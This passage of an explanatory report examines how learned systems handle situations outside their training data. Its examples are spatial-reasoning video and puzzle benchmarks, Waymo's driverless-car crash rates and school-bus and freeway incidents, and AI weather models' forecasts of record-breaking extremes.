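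The researchers tested the model on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about short videos of rooms. Training on the new dataset raised the model's score from 28.5 to 63.2 out of 100. The finished version, with seven billion parameters, scored 67.5, compared with 51.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of this gain came from learning which answers are common. Always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question, without looking at the video, would score 34.0, more than the model scored before the training. For counting objects, that strategy scores 62.1. After training on a single small source with 5,187 questions, the model's counting score rose from 18.1 to 63.8, barely above the strategy's score. On a version of the benchmark that removes such patterns, Cambrian-S scored 59.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.1. Cambrian-S still led by about 11 points, down from 16, so the training had taught it more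 than common answers.

VSI-Bench was also close to the training distribution. None of the test videos appeared in training, but some came from the same collections of scanned rooms, and most of the question types were the same. The exception was route planning, which VSI-590K doesn't include. Training raised the route-planning score from 24.6 to 36.6, compared with 28.3 for random guessing. The 12-point gain suggests that some of the learning carried over, but scores on the other seven types rose by 24 to 55 points.

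The sources also allow a rough comparison of variety and quantity. One had 5,187 questions about 199 videos, and another had 60,207 questions about 183 videos. The model scored 41.6 when trained on the first alone and 41.0 when trained on the second alone. A third source had 57,816 questions about 2,899 videos, and the model scored 51.0 when trained on it alone. This is not a controlled experiment, because the sources differ in other ways and some are closer to the test than others. But the result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping their robot.

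Training a version of the model only on VSI-590K gave the best VSI-Bench score, 69.2, but lowered its score on VideoMME, a general video test, from 62.6 to 54.1. Adding general videos to the training data nearly eliminated that loss but lowered the VSI-Bench score by about four points.

### The dispute over VSI-Super

Yang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, VSI-Super, by joining room tours into videos lasting from ten minutes to four hours. In the recall task, an out-of-place object such as a teddy bear appears in four spots, and the model must list those spots in the right order. In the counting task, the model must count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across all the rooms.

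| Length of video | Cambrian-S, recall | Cambrian-S, counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 minutes | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 120 minutes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The recall questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. The scores far below that presumably mean the model often failed to give a usable answer. On hour-long videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5 at recall and 10.9 at counting. Its counts stayed small no matter how many objects appeared.

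Yang and colleagues conclude that a purely data-driven approach faces fundamental limits within the current design of such models. But their experiment shows only that training on questions about short videos and single images did not prepare the model for very long tours. They did not train it on long tours with running totals, which would be the obvious data to try next.

The researchers added a component to Cambrian-S that predicts the next video frame. A large prediction error, called surprise, marks a frame as worth remembering or as the start of a new room. For the counting task, the system counts the objects in each segment between surprises and adds up the results. With these additions, Cambrian-S scored 40.0 at recall on hour-long videos and 42.0 at counting on ten-minute ones.

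Within weeks, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that neither task reliably measures spatial understanding. For the recall task, it introduced a simple program called NoSense, which compares each frame separately with the name of the inserted object and keeps the four best matches. The program then chooses the answer whose sequence of locations fits those frames. NoSense has no language model and no representation of how the rooms fit together, yet it scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones.

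To test counting, Udandarao and colleagues joined copies of the same ten-minute video end to end. The number of different chairs stayed the same, but Cambrian-S's count grew with each repeat. Its score fell from 42.0 to 3.6 after two repeats and to zero after five. Adding up the counts from each segment works only if the tour never returns to a room, which was always true of the original benchmark. This resembles shortcut learning, except that the shortcut was in the procedure Cambrian-S's developers designed for the task.

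In a reply printed with the critique, the Cambrian-S researchers call the experiments sound and accept that repeated rooms are a known limitation. They disagree about NoSense, arguing that hiding a phrase in a long document is a useful test of how well a language model handles long texts, even though a search function can find the phrase instantly. They also intended the system to watch without knowing the question, whereas NoSense uses the object's name to select its frames.

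NoSense did have an easier job, but no system needs to know a scene's layout to find four frames with a teddy bear and name the furniture beside it. A high recall score is therefore weak evidence of spatial understanding. Cambrian-S's low scores are likewise weak evidence that data cannot teach spatial understanding, because the model may have failed to find the right frames. The counting failure is better evidence about keeping track of a scene over time, since the system evidently did not recognise rooms it had already seen.

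### Visual puzzles for children

Comparing models with people avoids some of these problems, because it at least shows that the questions can be answered from the picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development for its 388 questions of 22 types. It leaves out pictures that require much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

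| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Choosing the view from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Paper folding | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some out of sight | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
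| Finding identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Matching the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so small differences in the table mean little. The low scores for blocks, tangled lines and identical figures are harder to dismiss as chance, because nearly all the models did badly on them.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These age comparisons are rough, because all the children came from one school population and 20 questions is a short test.

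The models' written reasoning contains some clues about what went wrong. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched to another line at a crossing and ended up at the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues call the problem a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models turn pictures into something like a description before reasoning about them, and so lose whatever is hard to put into words. The models did relatively well on patterns with rules that are easy to state, which fits this explanation.

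But the connector passes on lists of numbers, not sentences, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. If words were the only obstacle, letting a model draw the solution should remove it. Chen and colleagues tried this with image generators on an adapted set of 280 questions. The best one solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. Drawing alone wasn't enough, but the models and scoring method were different, so the result doesn't rule out a bottleneck in language.

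### Training, reasoning and tools

A higher score on any of these tests can come from better training data, longer reasoning before the answer, or tools such as a program that crops the image. The source matters for brittleness because training changes what the network has learned, whereas a tool can make up for a weakness the network still has.

Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 new questions similar to those in BabyVision. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that end in a correct answer. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score on following lines and paths went from 10.8% to 9.6%, a change small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of training mainly encourages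 longer and more structured reasoning, so even the overall gain isn't purely an effect of data.

Vo and colleagues tested models explicitly trained to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, on the altered pictures. These models averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five larger commercial models, and gave the expected answer less than half as often. Targeted data therefore seems to help, although these models also differ from the others in ways besides their training data. By contrast, in two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones and gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often.

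Longer reasoning produced modest gains. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% on BabyVision in its reasoning version and 19.5% in its ordinary version, but the reasoning version was slightly worse at spatial questions. The gap was larger for chess pieces in Vo and colleagues' test, where the three reasoning models scored above 26% and the other two below 10%. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on the altered pictures rose to about 40%, then declined. Models may reason longest about the hardest pictures, so the decline may not mean that extra reasoning does harm.

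When Vo and colleagues let o4-mini write code to crop and enlarge pictures, its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Accuracy rose much more when they removed the backgrounds themselves. The model used its tools on just 30% of the questions and usually answered straight away. Its accuracy kept rising when it worked with the tools for longer, so much of the problem was that it didn't check when it needed to.

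### Scores from later in 2026

The BabyVision scores from January 2026 are badly out of date. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7% for Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it can write and run Python programs. The best reported system can therefore now solve most of these puzzles. The best reported error rate has fallen from 50.3% to 14.3%, which is still more than twice the adults' 5.9%.

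It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model's own vision. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or search a maze for the exit, so a model with Python can solve some puzzles without following the lines itself. NVIDIA gives Kimi K3's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with images, both without tools (81.6) and with them (83.4), but it gives the BabyVision score only with Python. NVIDIA also notes that the pretraining datasets are undisclosed, so the puzzles may have been in-distribution.

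Kimi K3 did less well at counting in *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, a comparison by the computer-vision company Roboflow with results updated in November 2026. It scored 46.0, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6. Roboflow's questions differ from those in BabyVision, and access to tools may also explain part of the difference in results. Still, Kimi K3's score of 85.7 on children's puzzles does not mean that it can reliably count things in photographs.

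Surge AI's web page for *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI tax agents, also reports how the newest flagship models did on Chartography, a separate test of a related skill, interpreting specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. These scores don't show how well the models understand rooms, because reading a chart requires professional knowledge as well as attention to fine visual detail, and it doesn't involve hidden objects or changing viewpoints.

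The results on altered pictures and long videos come from an earlier generation of models. GPT-5 and Grok-4, in which Vo and colleagues found similar failures, date from 2025, as do Cambrian-S and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Later models may have improved as much on five-legged animals as Kimi K3 has on children's puzzles, or the improvement may depend on whether they zoom in. Looking more carefully also takes time. In Roboflow's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8.4 seconds per sample and Kimi K3 averaged 9.9, which is acceptable for a question about a photograph but too slow for a machine that has to react to moving objects.

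## Driving on public roads

Self-driving cars have probably gathered more experience in public places than any other machine that learns from examples. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A car in traffic can't set aside a situation it handles badly, as a laundry robot can with an item, so operators restrict where their cars go and keep collecting data on what still goes wrong.

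### Keeping the cars within known conditions

Waymo calls its system "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that does all the driving itself, but only in specified areas or conditions. Nobody has to take over, so the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

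More data widens the training distribution, while an operating limit narrows the range of situations the car encounters. A laundry sets the same kind of limit when it keeps beach towels away from its robot. A city is harder to control than a laundry, because even an operator that keeps its cars off freeways and out of snow can't rule out a broken traffic light on an approved street.

Regulators set the outer limits of where robotaxis may drive. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo did not say when it would operate throughout the larger area. The same month, it began offering freeway rides to the public, 16 years after Google started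 the project. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway miles are uneventful, but collisions are more severe at high speed, and roadworks and police operations look different from those on city streets.

Within the limits, an operator can add data aimed at known failures. When a car handles a situation badly, staff search the fleet's recordings for similar events. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, where they can move a parked bus or make a cyclist faster. They then retrain or rewrite the responsible part of the software, run the new version on many other scenes to check that it hasn't become worse elsewhere, and install it on a few cars before the rest.

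A larger fleet encounters rare events more often. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, an event that happens once in a million miles comes up about twice a week, and one that happens once in 100 million miles comes up about once a year.

### Crash rates inside the limits

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest figures run to June 2026.

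| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but with only about three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

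Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction could be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo doesn't apply it to serious crashes or crashes that set off airbags, where its advantage is at least as large. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles.

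The human drivers used the same kinds of street in the same areas, so easy roads are unlikely to explain most of the difference. But because of Waymo's operating limits, the result covers no freeway driving and almost no snow. Waymo can also suspend its service in bad conditions, as it did in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 after its cars had entered flooded streets. The human benchmark uses annual averages, so it includes crashes on such days. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

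These figures don't show how much worse the cars would do without the limits, because Waymo doesn't run driverless taxis outside them. The closest thing to a test of new places is a comparison between cities. Phoenix has had a public service since 2020, while Austin and Atlanta joined much later. The injury-crash rate was 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.52 in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, so performance did not collapse in the newer cities. However, the cars weren't entirely new to these cities, since Waymo tests its cars in a city before it opens a service there.

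Tesla gathers data from a much larger fleet of customers' cars, but there are no comparable figures to show whether that makes its driverless cars safer. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

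### What more recorded driving improves

Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how driving models improve with scale in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, who covered 5.6 million miles, or about 2% of the distance that the company's cars have since travelled without a driver. The recordings included roadworks, road closures, emergency vehicles and freeways.

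The models received a simplified description of the scene instead of camera images. It included the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the recent positions of everyone nearby. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, choosing small steps from a fixed list much as a language model chooses words. The main measure of error, the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual movement.

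Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. For the best model at each level of computing power C, the loss followed

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞,

where a and b are constants and b is negative. The first term is a power law that shrinks as C grows. The second, L∞, is an error floor. Part of this floor must be real unpredictability, since a pedestrian at a kerb may simply not have decided whether to cross. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified descriptions of the scene contribute more to it.

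They also calculated that with ten times the computing power, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and would train on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so it trained on far more examples relative to its size. One possible reason is that most driving is uneventful, such as going straight ahead, so a model needs a great deal of it to encounter less common situations.

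A lower loss does not guarantee better driving. A car's movements affect what happens next, so small errors can compound, as they did for the laundry robots that learned by imitation. Ordinary prediction tests don't measure this, because the model's output has no effect on what follows. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models to steer a simulated car along a route for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings and some reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had in the same scene.

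The number of failures fell as computing power grew, roughly tracking the loss. Earlier studies had found that prediction scores were a poor guide to simulated driving, but they compared models of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design. The loss can therefore help a developer decide whether to enlarge a model of this kind. It hasn't been shown to predict behaviour on the road, because the study didn't go beyond simulation. The failure count also combines collisions with excessive caution, so it could fall even if the number of collisions didn't change.

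The experiment also does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of larger models, since both grew together. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that examined the effect of data more directly, using 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of scenario. It found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data and improved greatly when the data included more examples of rare scenarios.

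Data from other people's driving could also help. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles driven by a safety driver. That would make it cheaper to prepare for a new city, although Waymo's cars collected all the observations, so they came only from places where those cars already drove.

### School buses in Austin

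Crash rates leave out dangerous mistakes that don't hurt anyone. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on or off. Drivers there must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off or the bus moves. Waymo was already familiar with school buses and the rule, and fixing the problem received plenty of attention.

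Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The fault therefore came from an update that changed how two parts of the software interacted, not from a shortage of school bus pictures.

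The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media coverage of an incident in Atlanta, and Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, records 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet, since the installation took until 17 November.

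The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This operating limit would have prevented nearly all encounters with school buses, without anyone having to understand the fault. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But it announced a recall on 5 December, which in this case meant formally reporting the defect to NHTSA, since the cars already had the correction.

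Waymo also collected data with the district that month, in a four-hour parking-lot session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo said its work with the district covered "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). A district official said two or three more violations followed the session. Parked buses would help a car recognise lights, but they offer little practice in deciding when to move again in traffic.

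One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street. NTSB found that the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Better recognition of buses might have made the question unnecessary.

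Ekbatani (2026), in School Transportation News, puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about eight weeks, of which about six were school weeks because of the winter holidays. The earlier rate would have produced about nine in that time, so the improvement could be real or due to chance. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence that the problem became rarer, though part of that period was summer holidays, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation.

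In November 2026, a year after Waymo had traced the fault and updated every car, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. It did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction was in place. Its list must include incidents beyond the district's first 24, since most of those happened before the correction.

Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3% of that number. Judging this record requires knowing Waymo's share of the traffic that meets school buses, which the citation figures don't include.

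### Roadworks on freeways

The cars also failed, were corrected and failed again on freeways, where they had carried passengers for only a few months. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed work zones in Arizona and California. The company suspended freeway rides in May and recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June. The recall report describes more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July.

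On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market. The company said the work-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

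Work zones are common, but crews arrange cones, signs and lorries differently at every site, so a car trained on data from many work zones can still meet an unfamiliar one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) notes that the November construction zone incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for the earlier ones. The DMV will lift the ban once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Until then, the ban protects road workers from a failure that the additional training and testing did not remove.

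None of this affects the crash table. The table covers only city streets, and it counts a car that enters a work zone or passes a school bus only if the car hits something.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Lung and Carlson report that the missing signals caused Waymo's cars to freeze and block other vehicles. The outage stopped many cars at once, whereas the school-bus violations had occurred one at a time over several months.

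Two fleets can have the same average failure rate even if the cars in one fail independently and the cars in the other fail together. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. If the stalls are independent, one car stalls in an average hour, and ten or more stall together in only about one hour in nine million. Now suppose instead that the cars stall only in power cuts, which happen in one hour out of every 1,000, and that every power cut stalls all of them. The average is still one stalled car per hour. But a tow truck can deal with one stalled car, whereas 1,000 would obstruct the streets when ambulances and repair crews most need to get through.

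Driverless cars are prone to making the same mistake because they run the same software. People also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but different ones, and most drivers keep moving. The three cars that entered the Burlingame closure are a small example of this shared failure, since whatever misled one evidently misled the others.

Failures on this scale also undermine the usual protection against brittleness of having the car stop or send a question to a person when the software's confidence is low. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs a one-minute answer every two hours, about eight remote workers are busy on average. If all 1,000 cars send a question in the same minute, ten workers need 100 minutes to answer them, and by then the first cars answered may have reached another dark traffic signal.

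Driving more miles is a slow way to prepare self-driving cars for a blackout. A thousand cars that record the same power cut provide many views of dark junctions, but only one example of how a city's traffic behaves in a blackout. Simulation is more promising, because a developer can switch off every traffic light in a simulated city as often as necessary. But the simulation has to include the whole fleet and the remote workers who assist it, because stopping at a dark junction and waiting for help could seem safe when cars are tested one at a time.

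## Forecasting record-breaking weather

Adding cars to a fleet captures rare driving events sooner, but adding weather instruments does not give developers more years of weather to learn from. Developers have trained many learned weather models on data from 1979 to 2017. If a storm of a certain strength occurs once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that those 39 years contain one is 1 − 0.999^39, or about 4%. For a 95% chance, a developer would need records covering almost 3,000 years. Climate scientists call an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the record a "gray swan".

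### Learned and physics-based forecasts

A physics-based model forecasts the weather by solving equations for the atmosphere's motion and heat. Those equations do not restrict temperature or wind to previously measured values.

Most learned models do not use physical equations. They train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines a physics-based model with observations. Training adjusts the network to predict the state of the global atmosphere several hours ahead from its current state. If each step covers six hours, a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, with each output serving as the next input. The trained network runs at least 10,000 times faster than a physics-based model and is often more accurate on average. But learned models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the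 starting conditions of each forecast, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Researchers can't check a forecast against a storm that hasn't happened. So in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made real storms unprecedented for FourCastNet, a learned weather model, by removing similar storms from its training data. They measured a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

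Sun and colleagues took the data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including all or nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the hurricane scale. For a control version, they removed the same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones. They made two more versions by removing strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained models on each version and on the full data, five times each from different random starting points. They then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

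The full version and the control tracked the strengthening of these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones did reasonably well for about a day, until the real storm approached 988 hPa. After that, its storms strengthened far more slowly and barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already past the 988 hPa limit, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The control's success shows that the smaller dataset wasn't the cause.

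In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and its central pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output indicated that it was unreliable. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem either, because this version matched the others on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths.

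The versions trained without one ocean's strong cyclones did much better on storms in that ocean. They predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong cyclones performed about as well as the full version. It may have done worse on the other 10 because few strong cyclones were left in its training data, since about half of all strong cyclones in the full data are from the Western Pacific.

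Sun and colleagues attribute the transfer to physics that the two oceans share. In both, rising moist air releases heat that drives the cyclone, and wind and pressure change together in much the same way. A strong Atlantic cyclone therefore helps show how a strong Pacific one develops, whereas a weak cyclone in either ocean doesn't show the later stages. The training data still included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but their low pressure alone didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure.

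The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in other models that learn the same way, but they did not test any.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first version released August 2025) tested already trained models on real record-breaking weather. The study compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with operational versions of the first two, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

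A record was any temperature or wind speed beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same calendar month and map grid cell. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, although a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. The learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all weather that year, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made).

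The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for record heat, too warm for record cold and too weak for record wind. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecast. For example, a model that never predicted anything above the old record would be off by at least 1 °C when the temperature beat that record by 1 °C, and by at least 4 °C when the margin was 4 °C. HRES also tended to underestimate record heat and wind, but by much less, and its error for cold records was nearly constant.

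### The dispute over scoring

In October 2026, two groups of academics, one of which included Zhang, published work that challenged this comparison. Part of the problem is that training of this kind usually minimises squared error, which makes a model's single-number forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a record 42 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C. The average is 36.6 °C. Always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of 3.24, while always forecasting 42 °C gives 32.4. But on the days that reach 42 °C, the 42 °C forecast is exactly right and the 36.6 °C forecast is 5.4 °C too low. Scoring forecasts only when a record occurs therefore favours a model that predicts too many records.

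Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms in 2022. They replaced Fuxi with Aurora, another learned model. For heat records, with lead times from one to ten days combined, the results were:

| Model | Actual records missed | Forecast records that didn't occur | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
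| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised many more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalises false alarms, the learned models did better than HRES at longer lead times. However, that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. After they corrected for each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records, the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

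The scoring problem probably doesn't explain all of the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues also made comparisons that count false alarms, and HRES still performed better. Its advantage was greatest at short lead times, when the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should do the least harm.

### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts representing different possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. None of the researchers is from Google.

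In forecasts of 2022 heat records made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% lower average error than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen had a 21% lower one. The error is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all the physics-based forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the learned models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

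Much of the physics-based ensemble's miss rate came from errors that are easy to correct. A standard statistical adjustment, fitted to forecasts from earlier years, reduced the rate to between 9% and 16%. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the learned models.

The result also depends on which estimate of past weather the forecasts are judged against. ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities than the two Google models for records at midnight Greenwich time, three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the Google models did better again, though by a smaller margin than against the operational analysis. At the stations, 50% to 52% of records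 were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

These models have not solved the problem for cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the same two Google models, under their research names GenCast and FGN, on storms from 2025. FGN (WeatherNext 2) predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But both learned models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The learned models may have copied this error from ERA5, which also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so it may not be purely a failure to extrapolate.

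### Beyond the range, or a new combination

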